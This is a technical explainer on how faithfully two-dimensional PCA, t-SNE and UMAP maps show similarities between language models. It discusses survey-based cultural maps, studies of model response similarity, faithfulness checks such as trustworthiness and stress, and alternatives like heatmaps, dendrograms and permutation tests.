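Another kind of map takes its axes from people's survey answers, so the models don't influence the axes. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao et al., 2023) placed five GPT models on the Inglehart-Welzel map, a well-known chart of national values. Its axes come from PCA on answers to ten survey questions about topics such as happiness, trust, religion and abortion. One axis runs from survival to self-expression values, and the other from traditional to secular values. All five models landed near English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

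*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) repeated the exercise with 12 models and 88 countries. Two models refused to answer some questions, so the researchers could not place them on the map. The other ten were all on the self-expression side, including those from Chinese developers. Their average position was only 0.39 map units from the earlier study's reference position for GPT models.

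The ten models are spread widely around that average. Half are more than 2 units from it, and the median distance between two models is 3.05, based on the published coordinates. The map is therefore evidence that the models share a leaning toward self-expression, but not that they cluster around one point.

As in the earlier example with politicians, if two models differ in a way that countries rarely do, the map shows little of that difference. Nguyen and Ahmad warn that models with identical coordinates may give substantially different answers to individual questions. A model can also appear near a country without answering as its people do, because the map uses only two combinations of the ten answers.

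Large distances on this map can also be misleading. Nguyen and Ahmad multiplied the two axes by 1.81 and 1.61 to match the published chart, so PCA's guarantee that distances on the map are never longer than the distances in the original data doesn't apply until a reader undoes this stretching.

### How far does wording move a model?

Nguyen and Ahmad also measured how much a model's position depends on the prompt. They wrote ten versions of the instructions in each of three tones (neutral, friendly and combative) and kept the survey questions the same. When the tone changed, Mistral-7B moved the most, by up to 2.41 map units, which is more than the distance between the two models in 18 of the 45 possible pairs. Qwen2.5-3B moved by at most 0.11.

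To compare wording with differences between models on each question, they calculated

(spread over repeated runs + spread over wordings) / spread between models

where each spread is a standard deviation. A value above 1 means that the combined noise exceeds the differences between models. This happened in 49 of 117 combinations of model and question, or 42%. Adding the two kinds of noise is deliberately cautious. If they are independent, their combined spread would be smaller, and fewer combinations might exceed 1.

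Reliability varied even between closely related models. GPT-4o exceeded 1 on six of the ten questions, and GPT-4o-mini on two. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated how justifiable homosexuality is, 25 of 29 alternative prompts changed its answer. A single point on the map can't show this variation, so Nguyen and Ahmad recommend reporting a region of uncertainty around each model's position.

### Do metaphors about time form two clusters?

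Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, drew a different kind of PCA plot, in which each point is one response. They asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and converted the responses to embeddings. The plot shows a large group around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". One version of the caption describes "two primary clusters", and another only two prominent regions in the projection.

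*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) disputes the two-cluster description, using new responses from 15 models on 12 topics, including time. Two PCA axes captured only 25–41% of the variance, and reaching 90% took 60–110 axes. These figures show that a two-axis plot leaves out most of the variation, but they can't rule out two groups. In the six-model example with 100 added to every squared distance, the first axis held only 21% of the variance even though there were two real groups.

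Clustering in the full space is more direct evidence. The original researchers shared responses from a different panel of 43 models with Schaeffer and colleagues, who applied three clustering methods to them. Depending on the method and settings, their main analyses found 4, 5, 42 or 44 clusters. This range suggests that the number of clusters isn't well defined, but none of these results supports two.

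The models rely heavily on one metaphor for time, but the rest of their responses form many smaller groups rather than a single second cluster. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label what each response compared time to. Rivers appeared in 90.2% of the shared responses and weaving in 3.3%. In the new responses, rivers appeared in 80.5% and weaving in 13.6%, and both sculptors and pickpockets were more common than weavers.

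Of the 12 topics, time had the least variety within individual models' responses, so a plot of another topic would probably show less repetition.

### How similar are answers from different models?

Jiang and colleagues also compared full embeddings for 100 open-ended prompts. The average similarity between two models' responses to the same prompt ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Responses to unrelated prompts had a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that this baseline is too easy to beat, because answers to the same prompt share a topic and often a format even when their ideas differ.

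They therefore measured the similarity of responses that expressed different ideas to the same prompt. The median was 0.70 to 0.72, close to the lower end of the range between models. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8, the main threshold for calling responses alike. The original study's pairs exceeded it two to three times as often, so they were still more alike than responses expressing different ideas. Neither study measured the similarity of people's answers to these prompts, so it is unclear whether models' answers are more alike than people's.

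Jiang and colleagues also took the 50 most similar responses to each prompt and counted how many models wrote them. The average was about 8, which they compare with the count of 1 that would result if one model had written all 50. Schaeffer and colleagues object that the measure lacks a baseline for what the count would be if the models couldn't be told apart.

That baseline can be calculated because each prompt has 1,250 responses, 50 from each of the 25 models. If the models were interchangeable, any 50 responses chosen for their content would come from about 22 models on average. The actual count is 8, so the models' answers overlap but still differ in recognizable ways. The study doesn't track these similarities over time, so it can't show whether the models are becoming more alike.

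## Which checks show whether a map is faithful?

No single check can show that a map is faithful, because a map can keep some properties of the full space and lose others. Trustworthiness and continuity test whether it keeps near neighbors, but they can't detect an exaggerated gap. Detecting one requires a check on the distances themselves, such as stress or a plot of map distance against true distance. Repeated runs show how much of the map depends on chance. None of these checks can reveal a poorly chosen distance measure, because they all rely on the distances it produces.

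### Trustworthiness and continuity

A map can get neighbors wrong in two ways. It can put a model beside others that it doesn't resemble, or it can separate models that are close in the full space. Venna and Kaski (2005), in *Local multidimensional scaling with controlled tradeoff between trustworthiness and continuity*, give a score for each kind of error. For N models and neighborhoods of k models,

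trustworthiness = 1 − 2 / (N·k·(2N − 3k − 1)) · Σᵢ Σⱼ (r(i, j) − k)

The inner sum runs over the false neighbors of model i, which are among its k nearest models on the map but not in the full space. The rank r(i, j) is 1 if j is the model nearest to i in the full space, 2 if it is the second nearest, and so on. A false neighbor ranked k + 1 adds 1 to the sum, and one ranked last adds N − 1 − k. The factor in front scales the total so that a map scores 1 if it has no false neighbors and 0 if every model's k nearest neighbors on the map are the k models farthest from it in the full space.

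Continuity has the same form:

continuity = 1 − 2 / (N·k·(2N − 3k − 1)) · Σᵢ Σⱼ (r̂(i, j) − k)

The inner sum runs over lost neighbors, the points that are among the k nearest to i in the full space but not on the map, and r̂(i, j) is j's rank on the map.

Improving one score often lowers the other. Venna and Kaski mapped points from the surface of a sphere with a method that lets the user decide which error matters more. When they set it to consider only trustworthiness, the method cut the sphere open into roughly two discs. This avoids false neighbors but separates neighboring points on either side of the cut. PCA flattens the front of the sphere onto the back, which creates many false neighbors but keeps true neighbors together. Venna and Kaski argue that trustworthiness often matters more, because readers notice which points are close together on the map.

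A useless map still has a trustworthiness of about 0.5, which is what Venna and Kaski found for random neighborhoods. For 32 models with k = 5, the expected value is 0.53. What counts as a good score also depends on the data. At k = 10, their method scored above 0.95 on points from a curved sheet, but below 0.8 at every setting on 1,278 gene-expression profiles with 1,339 dimensions. Log-likelihood vectors, which also vary in many dimensions, are probably closer to the gene-expression profiles.

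Scikit-learn's trustworthiness function accepts a distance matrix and uses five neighbors by default. The number of neighbors, k, must be less than half the number of models, so it can be at most 15 for 32 models. The choice of k should also depend on family size. In Qiao and colleagues' panel, a Gemini model has only three siblings, so at k = 5 at least two of its true neighbors come from other families. A score at k = 3 would better test whether the map keeps that family together.

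### How a high average hides a misplaced model

With 32 models and k = 5, the factor in front of the sum is 1/3,840. Suppose a map gives one model a false neighbor that truly ranks last of the other 31, and has no other errors. The sum is then 31 − 5 = 26, and trustworthiness is 1 − 26/3,840, or about 0.993.

Even a completely misplaced model barely changes the average. If its five neighbors on the map are the models least like it, the sum is 120 and the map still scores 0.969.

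A hidden outlier has a similar effect. Suppose gpt-2 is the farthest model from each of the others, but a map places it inside a family, among the five nearest neighbors of five models. Each of those five models adds 26 to the sum, so trustworthiness is 0.966. Continuity is 0.999, because each of the five has one true neighbor that moves only from fifth place to sixth. The map would look excellent if its caption reported both scores.

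Researchers should therefore report a score for each model. *Channel Charting* (2018), which maps the positions of phones from their radio signals, gives the formula for a single point:

trustworthiness of i = 1 − 2 / (k·(2N − 3k − 1)) · Σⱼ (r(i, j) − k)

The average of these scores is the trustworthiness of the whole map. The completely misplaced model would score 0, which would be easy to see in a list of the individual scores.

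The hidden outlier, gpt-2, is harder to find this way. Its own score could be a perfect 1, because even a remote model has five nearest neighbors, and the map may have placed gpt-2 among them. The error instead lowers the scores of the five models around it on the map to 0.78. A list of each model's false neighbors would include gpt-2 five times.

### What neighbor ranks leave out

Trustworthiness and continuity depend only on the order of distances, and adding a constant to every squared distance doesn't change that order. In the six-model example, the t-SNE map with one spot per developer therefore scores 1 on both measures with or without the added 100, even though the map exaggerates the gap between developers when the 100 is added.

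Trustworthiness can be higher for a map that exaggerates the difference between developers. On the PCA map of the enlarged distances, A1 and A2 are farther from each other than from the B models, so each has one false neighbor. At k = 2 that map scores about 0.87, if tied models share their average rank. A researcher who picked the map with the highest trustworthiness would choose the t-SNE map, although the PCA map shows more accurately how little the developers differ.

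A map can also lose distances and still get a perfect score. On the PCA map of the original six models, all three B models are at the same point, though they are 1 apart in the matrix. Both scores are 1 because each model's two nearest neighbors are still its siblings.

Switching to another neighbor score may not help. *A New Method for Performance Analysis in Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction* (2017) lists several alternatives, including mean relative rank errors and the local continuity meta-criterion, but these also use ranks.

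The same caution applies when researchers use trustworthiness to choose settings, as the study of emotion representations did for its UMAP maps. This can find the setting that best preserves near neighbors. But the highest score will tend to be somewhat too high because it was picked from several, and it doesn't show whether the width of any gap on the map is accurate.

### Checking the distances themselves

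Stress compares the lengths of distances as well as their order. Raw stress grows with the number of models and the units of the matrix, so it is easier to interpret after dividing by the squared distances:

normalized stress = √( Σ (D − d)² / Σ D² )

D is a pair's distance in the matrix, d is its distance on the map, and the sums run over all pairs. The units of a t-SNE or UMAP map are arbitrary, so researchers should first multiply all the map distances by the factor that minimizes the stress. *Improving Channel Charting with Representation-Constrained Autoencoders* (2019) reports a version called Kruskal's stress alongside trustworthiness and continuity, because those two scores don't measure overall structure.

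Adding 100 to every squared distance raises the normalized stress of the t-SNE map of the six models from 0.38 to 0.63. The PCA map of the enlarged distances has a stress of 0.48, so stress ranks it above the t-SNE map, the reverse of their ranking by trustworthiness.

A single stress value doesn't show where the errors are, and large distances, such as those to gpt-2, influence it most. Recomputing stress without gpt-2 would show how well the map places the other models.

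A plot of distances gives more detail, with one dot for each pair of models. The horizontal axis shows the pair's distance in the matrix, and the vertical axis shows its distance on the map. A panel of 32 models has 496 dots, and a perfect map would put them all on a straight line through the origin. Where the dots spread out vertically, the map shows different distances for pairs that are equally far apart in the matrix.

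Both axes of this plot must start at zero. For the six models with 100 added, the t-SNE map produces six dots at (10.05, 0) and nine at (10.20, 3.2). These dots look like a good fit if the horizontal axis runs from 10.0 to 10.25. If it starts at zero, they form an almost vertical column, which shows how much the map has exaggerated a small difference.

### What correlations and silhouette scores add

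Many papers report the correlation between map distances and true distances instead of a plot. A correlation can't detect this exaggeration either, because it doesn't change when every distance grows by the same amount. The six-model example has only two different distances in the matrix and two on the map, so the ordinary and rank correlations are both exactly 1, with or without the added 100.

An outlier can also inflate the ordinary correlation. Suppose the 31 true distances to gpt-2 are all 90, and the other 465 average 30 with a standard deviation of 10. If a map reproduces the gpt-2 distances exactly, but its other distances have the right average and spread and no relation to the true ones, the ordinary correlation would still be 0.69. The rank correlation would be only 0.18, so rank correlation is the better choice for a panel with an extreme model.

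Researchers can detect an exaggerated gap by computing silhouette scores for the same groups twice, once from the distance matrix and once from the map. In the six-model example with 100 added, the scores are 0.015 and 1. The score from the map alone isn't evidence about the models. Switching to another common measure of separation, such as the Calinski-Harabasz or Dunn index, wouldn't change this, since *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* proves the same results for those two.

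The groups should come from outside the map, such as from the developers' names. If a researcher chooses the groups by circling clusters on the map, their score on that map is almost certain to be high. By convention, a model that is the only member of its group scores 0, so a panel in which many developers have only one model will have a low average whatever the map looks like.

### Redrawing the map

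Researchers should redraw a t-SNE or UMAP map with several seeds and a range of settings. For a panel of 32 models, perplexities of 3, 5, 10 and 15 would cover most of the useful range. If a group appears at only one perplexity, the map is weak evidence for it.

Comparing two maps point by point requires aligning them first, as in a leave-one-out redraw. Researchers can then use the measure that Liu and colleagues applied when they added a point to a dataset:

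relative movement = ‖Y − Ỹ‖ / ‖Y‖

Y and Ỹ are the tables of coordinates in the two maps, with the center of the first map at zero.

This measure can overstate how much two runs disagree. If they place the same families in different corners, nearly every point moves a long way, even though all the models may keep the same neighbors. Researchers should therefore also count how many of each model's nearest neighbors stay the same from run to run. If the neighbors stay the same while the coordinates change, readers can rely on the families but not on their arrangement.

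Resampling the prompts is a more demanding test, because it changes the distance matrix as well as the map. Researchers can draw a new sample of the same size from their prompts, allowing repeats, then recompute the matrix and redraw the map. Repeating this a hundred times shows how often two models remain neighbors. DynamicViz, a tool for maps of cells, resamples the points instead. On a model map, this would duplicate some models, and duplicates alone can change a t-SNE layout, so resampling prompts is safer.

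Resampled prompts come from the same collection, so they can't show how the map would change with a different kind of prompt. If the collection combines several benchmarks, leaving out one benchmark at a time is a stricter test. Resampling prompts also reuses the same answers, so any constant that sampling noise adds to the distances will be about the same each time.

### Shuffled data as a baseline

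Shuffling shows what patterns a method draws when the models have nothing in common. For each prompt, researchers randomly reassign the answers among the models, then recompute the matrix and redraw the map with the same settings. They should move each encoded answer as a whole, because shuffling its numbers separately would produce combinations that no real answer has.

After shuffling, each "model" is a random mixture of all the models' answers, so any clumps on the map must come from chance and the method. If the real map's clumps are no tighter or larger than these, they aren't evidence of families. The shuffled map also gives a baseline for trustworthiness. This baseline should be higher than the 0.53 expected from random neighbors, because t-SNE and UMAP also preserve some of the neighbors that arise by chance in the shuffled data.

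Beating this baseline shows that the models' answers aren't interchangeable, but it doesn't confirm a particular family or the width of a gap. The six models with 100 added would probably beat it, because their small differences follow a consistent pattern that shuffling destroys.

### Why agreement doesn't prove accuracy

Agreement between seeds rules out error from the program's random choices, but a reproducible map can still be misleading. PCA gives the same map every time, apart from flipped axes, even when it puts different models at the same point. Starting t-SNE from PCA makes its maps nearly reproducible, even if the groups they show barely differ in the original data.

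Different methods can share errors as well. t-SNE and UMAP both rely on near neighbors and hide outliers, so they may both place an unusual model inside a family. They also start from the same matrix, so they share any errors in it. Comparing matrices doesn't test the map either. Qiao and colleagues report rank correlations of 0.92 and 0.77 between their main distances and their two alternative measures, but these correlations don't depend on the map.

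Xia, Lee and Li (2024), in *Statistical method scDEED for detecting dubious 2D single-cell embeddings*, treat agreement between t-SNE and UMAP maps as a sign of improvement. With default settings, the two methods arranged four types of human blood cells in different orders around the map, but after tuning the orders matched. The researchers also compared clusters on the maps with known cell types, which is better evidence because it doesn't use one map to confirm another. In five of six cases, clusters from the tuned maps matched the known types more closely than clusters from the original maps.

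Disagreement between runs is more informative than agreement. If the order of the families around the map changes with the seed, the data and settings don't determine that order, so there is no basis for interpreting it.

### scDEED's reliability score

Some tools flag unreliable points automatically, and two of them could be adapted to maps of model behavior. One, scDEED by Xia and colleagues, scores each cell's reliability by correlating two lists of its map distances to other cells. The first list covers the half of all cells nearest to it in the full space, ordered by distance in that space. The second covers the half nearest to it on the map, ordered by distance on the map. If the map has kept the neighbors in order, the lists are identical and the score is 1.

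scDEED sets its cutoffs by shuffling the data, drawing a new map and recomputing the scores. It labels a cell dubious if its score is at or below the 5th percentile of the scores from the shuffled data, and trustworthy if it is at or above the 95th.

Xia and colleagues tested scDEED on a published t-SNE map of 24,985 cells from the freshwater animal *Hydra*. At the original perplexity of 40, 4.77% of the cells were dubious. One type of nerve cell appeared as two separate clusters, and scDEED flagged one of them. The two clusters had almost indistinguishable gene activity, so the split was probably an artifact. At a perplexity of 230, which gave the fewest dubious cells, the clusters joined and only 0.51% of the cells were dubious.

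The results were less reassuring for a UMAP map of 29,297 lung cells. Tuning reduced the share of dubious cells from 3.14% to 2.04%, but only 58.84% qualified as trustworthy. The remaining 39% fell between the two cutoffs, so a low share of dubious points doesn't mean that the rest are trustworthy.

scDEED uses only the order of distances in the full space, so its reliability score can't detect an exaggerated gap. It would also need changes for a small panel. Shuffling 32 models once gives 32 scores, and the 5th percentile then depends on the lowest two or three. Repeating the shuffle many times would give a steadier cutoff. Of the perplexities that scDEED tries by default, only the lowest, 20, is possible with 32 models.

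### Scores for sudden jumps

Liu and colleagues' tool looks for points where a small change in the data would cause a large change on the map. Their perturbation score for a point with profile xᵢ and map position yᵢ is

largest value of ‖fᵢ(xᵢ + λe) − yᵢ‖

where fᵢ gives the point's best position on the map while all the others stay fixed. The tool moves the profile a chosen distance λ in each direction e along the first three PCA axes, forward and backward, and keeps the largest movement on the map. A high score means that the point is close to a boundary where it would jump to another group. A merged model that is about equally close to two families should score high.

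The researchers tested the score on texture images that t-SNE had placed inside groups of animal and vehicle photographs. In three selected groups, the score distinguished textures from photographs with an average accuracy of 0.75, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two standard methods for detecting unusual data scored 0.698 and 0.410. The score is useful for deciding which points to inspect, but it would miss some misplaced ones.

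Liu and colleagues' singularity score measures how sensitive a point's position is to extremely small changes. When perplexity is too low, high scores appear all over the map, along with small false clusters. As perplexity rises, the highest scores fall quickly and then level off. They recommend a perplexity near where the scores level off, since a much higher one can merge real groups.

### How the tools compare

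Each team's comparisons favor its own tool. On a simulated rolled-up sheet that t-SNE had broken in two, Liu and colleagues found high perturbation scores exactly at the break, while scDEED flagged most of the points. Xia and colleagues criticize another tool, EMBEDR, for flagging most of the *Hydra* cells. They argue that if EMBEDR were right, the published map would be meaningless, but this assumes that the map was mostly right. Their objection that EMBEDR tends to choose the highest available perplexity is stronger, because the t-SNE objective usually falls as perplexity rises.

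The tools can also recommend very different settings. For 421 mouse stem cells, one of scDEED's two rules gave a perplexity of 3, DynamicViz gave 20, and the singularity score gave 25. Liu and colleagues measured how well distances to each cell's neighbors on the map correlated with those in the full space. The median correlation was 0.50 at perplexity 3 and 0.55 to 0.56 at the other two. On mouse brain data, the singularity score's perplexity of 95 did slightly worse (0.41) than the 145 given by EMBEDR and scDEED's other rule (0.42).

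These tests used cells, images and simulated points. Liu and colleagues' two scores assume that changing one point hardly moves the others. They checked this only on datasets much larger than most model panels, and it may not hold for a panel of 32 models, where each model is a much larger part of the data. They also acknowledge that the scores may miss distortions with other causes, such as the starting positions.

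### Choosing a set of checks

The most useful checks for a small panel need only the distance matrix and the map coordinates, so readers can run them on a published map if the researchers release both. The table lists what each check tests and what it can miss.

| Check | Property tested | Fault it can miss | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | Neighbors on the map are true neighbors | Exaggerated gaps, or one misplaced model | Distance matrix and map |
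| Continuity | True neighbors stay together on the map | Outliers drawn inside a group | Distance matrix and map |
| Trustworthiness of each model | Which models have false neighbors | Exaggerated gaps | Distance matrix and map |
| Normalized stress | Overall match between distances | Errors among similar models when some distances are very large | Distance matrix and map |
| Distance plot | How map distance changes with true distance | Which models cause the errors, unless the dots have labels | Distance matrix and map |
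| Rank correlation | Order of distances across all pairs | Exaggerated gaps | Distance matrix and map |
| Silhouette score in both spaces | Separation of known groups | Wrong arrangement of the groups | Distance matrix, map and group labels |
| Several seeds | Effect of the program's random choices | Errors that every run repeats | Distance matrix and software settings |
| Range of settings | Effect of perplexity or n_neighbors | Errors that occur at every setting | Distance matrix and software settings |
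| Resampled prompts | Effect of the particular prompts drawn | Behavior that none of the prompts elicit | Answers or scores for each prompt |
| Shuffled answers | Patterns that arise without real similarities | Exaggeration of small but real differences | Answers or scores for each prompt |
| scDEED | Order of near and mid-range neighbors | Exaggerated gaps | Profiles and software settings |
| Perturbation score | Models that could jump to another group | Errors caused by the starting positions | Profiles, map and software settings |
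| Singularity score | False small clusters from low perplexity | Errors caused by the starting positions | Distance matrix, map and software settings |

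## Are two-dimensional maps worth making, and what can replace them?

A two-dimensional map is worth making when there are too many models to compare pair by pair, as long as researchers check any pattern they see in it against the full-dimensional data. For a few dozen models, they can print the whole distance matrix instead, which avoids projection error. The fullest debate about such maps is in single-cell biology, where researchers measure the activity of thousands of genes in each cell and routinely plot the cells with t-SNE or UMAP.

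### The case against the maps

Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, argue that these maps do more harm than good when researchers use them to explore data. They listed each cell's 30 nearest neighbors in the full space and its 30 nearest on the map, then compared the lists using the Jaccard distance, which is 1 minus the fraction of all listed cells that appear on both lists. The average distance was consistently above 0.7, so typically fewer than 14 of a cell's 30 nearest neighbors in the full space were also among its 30 nearest on the map.

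Larger patterns also changed. When they ranked cell types by their distance from one another, the rankings on the map had a correlation of at most 0.4 with those in the full space. They also picked out small groups in which all the cells were about equally far apart. UMAP scattered tight groups across the map in the same way as widely spaced ones.

One of their examples shows how this could mislead a researcher. They merged two sets of pancreas cells twice, once with MNN and once with Scanorama. Both programs mixed the cells to a similar extent in the full space, but on the UMAP maps the cells looked well mixed after MNN and unmixed after Scanorama. A reader could conclude from the maps that Scanorama had failed.

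Chari and Pachter built Picasso to show how arbitrary a layout can be. Picasso is a neural network that arranges cells in any chosen outline, such as an elephant, while partly preserving the distances between cells. In their tests, the elephant map preserved the distances between cell types about as well as t-SNE and UMAP did, and it preserved the spread within each type better.

### The reply

Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced the elephant's scores but objected to the choice of measures. Both concern distances, which are not what t-SNE and UMAP optimize, and a two-axis PCA map had scored best on them. Lause and his co-authors added measures of neighbors and cell types:

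| Measure | t-SNE and UMAP | PCA and the elephant |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: how often neighbors on the map share a cell's type | above 90% | below 62% |
| Recall: share of a cell's ten true neighbors that the map keeps | above 15% | below 5% |

Cell types also formed more distinct groups on the t-SNE and UMAP maps, with silhouette scores more than 0.3 higher. The type labels came from earlier clustering of the same data, which could have favored some methods. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison on simulated cells with known types and reached the same conclusions.

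The silhouette result supports the maps less strongly than the other two results do. Silhouette scores were much higher on the t-SNE and UMAP maps than in the full space, but a map that exaggerates the separation between groups would also score higher. Lause and colleagues take the higher scores as a sign that distances in many dimensions are uninformative, so a map may do better not to copy them.

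### Why the two sides disagree

The two sides largely agree that the maps lose most exact neighbors, and they disagree mainly about whether this matters. In the reply's own tests, recall was below 40% for every method.

Suppose a map draws a type of 1,000 cells as one island but shuffles the cells inside it. Accuracy is then 100%, but recall is about 1%. The map would be useful to a biologist who wants to see which types exist, but not to one who wants to trace how individual cells develop.

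The findings conflict more directly on how accurately cell labels can be predicted from two-dimensional maps. Chari and Pachter predicted each cell's label from its 50 nearest neighbors and found that predictions from two-dimensional maps were consistently less accurate than those from higher-dimensional data. Lause and colleagues found that accuracy on t-SNE and UMAP maps was similar to or higher than in the full space. The two tests used different data and different numbers of neighbors, so neither result refutes the other.

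The reply refutes the claim that t-SNE and UMAP maps are no more faithful than a map shaped like an elephant. It deliberately leaves aside the rest of the original paper, including the results on mixed datasets. Both sides advise against calculating anything from map coordinates, but they still disagree about using maps for exploration. Chari and Pachter think that researchers who don't know which features of a map are distorted end up investigating the method and the data at once. Lause and colleagues recommend using maps to form hypotheses, which researchers should then check in the full space.

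### Can a plane even hold the neighbors?

Preserving neighbors is easier than preserving distances, but it can still be impossible in two dimensions. Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025), in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, represent the data as a graph that links neighboring points. The strict version of their requirement is that, for a single cutoff r, linked points are less than r apart on the map and unlinked points are at least r apart.

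A base model with six fine-tuned versions can break this rule. Suppose each version is a neighbor of the base model, but no two versions are neighbors of each other. On the map, all six must lie within r of the base model and more than r from one another. Any two versions must then be more than 60 degrees apart around the base model, and at most five can fit at that spacing.

For almost all graphs on n points, the researchers prove that an ordinary Euclidean map needs at least

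n/15 − 1/4

dimensions. This comes to about 68 dimensions for 1,018 points and 3.1 for 50. For 32 points it is only 1.9, so the theorem doesn't rule out a flat map of a panel that small.

"Almost all graphs" also describes an unusual kind of data. In a typical large random graph, each point is linked to about half of the others, while researchers usually care about a model's five or ten nearest neighbors. Snoeck and colleagues have a separate result for graphs in which every point has the same small number of links. For 1,018 points with ten links each, it proves only that a map needs at least about 1.1 dimensions, which is too few to rule out a flat map. The theorems therefore show that flat maps must fail on most large random graphs, but not that any particular model map has the wrong neighbors.

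If the map must also leave a gap between the distances of neighbors and non-neighbors, the number of dimensions it needs still grows with the logarithm of n, even when the points form clear groups in which every two members are linked. This is compatible with the proofs that t-SNE separates groups, because those proofs don't cover whether each point keeps its neighbors.

### What the 2025 review recommends

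De Bodt and colleagues side mostly with the defenders. Kobak is a senior author of both their review and the reply, and McInnes, one of UMAP's creators, also co-wrote the review, so it is not independent. They compare maps to microscopes, which can reveal things nobody thought to look for. For example, some of them had found clusters of retracted papers on a map of research abstracts. Maps can also expose duplicated samples and wrong labels.

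Their advice is nevertheless strict. Researchers should not base definitive claims on a two-dimensional map, or run clustering or regression on its coordinates. They should test every pattern independently and say so if a map prompted a later analysis. The review also recommends:

- comparing several methods and settings, and reporting which ones the researchers tried
- giving the software version, the settings and a measure of the map's quality
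- drawing both axes to the same scale
- removing tick marks and axis labels from t-SNE and UMAP maps, because they suggest that distances on the map are measurable

The review cites a study in which people preferred eye-catching maps, and the separation between groups influenced that preference. Researchers who choose the best-looking of several maps may therefore favor the one that most exaggerates this separation.

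### What changes with a few dozen models

Maps of language models are distorted in the same ways as maps of cells because the methods are the same, but the scores aren't comparable. On a map of 10,000 cells, random placement would keep about 0.1% of each cell's ten nearest neighbors, so a recall of 15% is far better than chance. On a map of 32 models, random placement would keep about 32%, so the same recall would be worse than chance.

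The defense that a map can show the right type without the right neighbors is also less useful for small families. In the six-model example, each model has only two siblings from the same developer, so a map that places every model beside its siblings has also kept the exact neighbors.

The main difference between single-cell datasets and panels of language models is size. A dataset of 20,000 cells has about 200 million pairs, too many to read, while 32 models have 496. Researchers also usually know each model's developer and approximate release date, so they need a map less to find groups. Chari and Pachter suggest heatmaps and dendrograms for showing relationships between groups of cells, and both are practical for a small panel of models.

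| Alternative | What it keeps | What it distorts or leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered heatmap | Every distance, shown as a color | Small differences are hard to see, and the order of rows can hide or suggest groups |
| Neighbor table with intervals | The listed distances and their uncertainty | All distances to models not on the list |
| Dendrogram | The order in which groups merge, and the distance at each merger | Individual distances and gradual change |
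| Permutation test | Evidence for or against one stated hypothesis | The size of the difference, unless researchers report it too |

### Ordered heatmaps

A heatmap is the distance matrix with a color in place of each number. It needs no projection, but someone has to choose the order of the models. If the six models appear in the order A1, B1, A2, B2, A3, B3, the heatmap is a checkerboard. Grouping the models by developer turns the checkerboard into two blocks, although the distances are the same.

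Qiao and colleagues ordered the 32 models in their heatmap by family and release date. The heatmap shows blocks of small distances within families, while gpt-2 and qwen-2.5-72b-instruct stand out as rows of large distances. Because the order doesn't depend on the distances, the blocks are evidence of family resemblance. If a program sorts the models by similarity, small distances tend to gather along the diagonal even in random data.

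The color scale can also mislead. Distances in that panel vary so widely that, on a linear scale, a difference of 10 between two recent models spans less than a tenth of the colors. When 100 is added to every squared distance among the six models, the distances barely vary. A scale from 10.05 to 10.20 would show sibling and unrelated pairs in colors from opposite ends of the range, exaggerating the gap much as t-SNE does, while a scale starting at zero would make them nearly the same color.

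### Neighbor tables with intervals

A neighbor table lists the models nearest to each model, with their distances. The distances matter because even an extreme outlier has a nearest neighbor. An interval shows whether the order of the neighbors could be due to the particular prompts used.

Suppose A2's average distance from A1 is 20.1 and A3's is 20.4, measured over the same prompts. For each prompt, researchers can subtract A2's distance from A3's. If these differences have a standard deviation of 10, then with 10,000 prompts the 95% interval for the average difference is about 0.1 to 0.5, so A2 is probably nearer to A1. With 256 prompts, the interval is −0.9 to 1.5, so the order is uncertain.

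The interval should be computed for the difference between the two distances, as here, and not for each distance separately. A hard prompt may increase both distances, and subtracting removes that shared variation. Generation noise also adds to each distance, and even a narrow interval doesn't correct for that.

### Dendrograms

The height of each join in a dendrogram shows how far apart the two groups are. Qiao and colleagues merged groups by average linkage. For the six models, this rule joins siblings at height 1 and the two developers at height 2, so the dendrogram reproduces every distance. With 100 added to the squared distances, the heights become 10.05 and 10.20. If the height axis starts at zero, the dendrogram shows that models from different developers are barely farther apart than siblings, which the t-SNE map does not show.

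Gradual change is harder to show in a dendrogram. Suppose three successive releases, X, Y and Z, lie on a line at 0, 1 and 2.1. Average linkage first joins X and Y at height 1, then adds Z at 1.6, the average of its distances to the other two. The dendrogram therefore shows Z as equally far from X and Y, though its true distances are 2.1 and 1.1. If Z moved only slightly, to 1.9, Y would pair with Z instead of X, and the dendrogram would show a different lineage.

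These three releases fit a tree perfectly if its branches can have different lengths, since a straight line is a simple tree. A dendrogram also requires the two largest distances among any three models to be equal. The low average four-point defect for the 32 models therefore doesn't show that a dendrogram fits them.

Readers should also ignore which models are next to each other along the bottom, because flipping the two branches at any join leaves the dendrogram equally correct. A dendrogram of 32 models therefore has 2³¹, or about 2 billion, valid orders.

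### Permuting developer labels

Researchers don't need a map to test whether models from the same developer behave alike. They can choose a statistic, such as the average distance between models from different developers minus the average distance between models from the same developer. They then reassign the developer labels in every possible way and recompute the statistic each time. The p-value is the share of assignments, including the original, that give a value at least as large as the original's.

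In the six-model example, the statistic for the real labels is 2 − 1 = 1. There are 20 ways to label three models A and the other three B. Only the real assignment and the one that swaps the two labels give a statistic of 1. The other 18 mix the developers. If A1, A2 and B1 share a label, for instance, the average distance is 1.67 within groups and 1.56 between them, so the statistic is −0.11.

The p-value is therefore 2/20, or 0.1. This is the lowest value possible with this panel, however far apart the developers are, so the test can never reach the usual threshold of 0.05. With four models per developer, there are 70 assignments, and the lowest possible p-value falls to 2/70, or 0.029.

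The p-value also does not measure the size of the difference. Adding 100 to every squared distance leaves the p-value at 0.1 but lowers the statistic from 1 to 0.15. In a large panel, a difference that small could produce a very low p-value, so researchers should report both the p-value and the statistic.

Qiao and colleagues' panel has far too many possible label assignments to try, but 9,999 random ones would be enough. The statistic could be the number of models whose nearest neighbor is from the same family. A stricter version would account for release dates by exchanging labels only among models released at about the same time.

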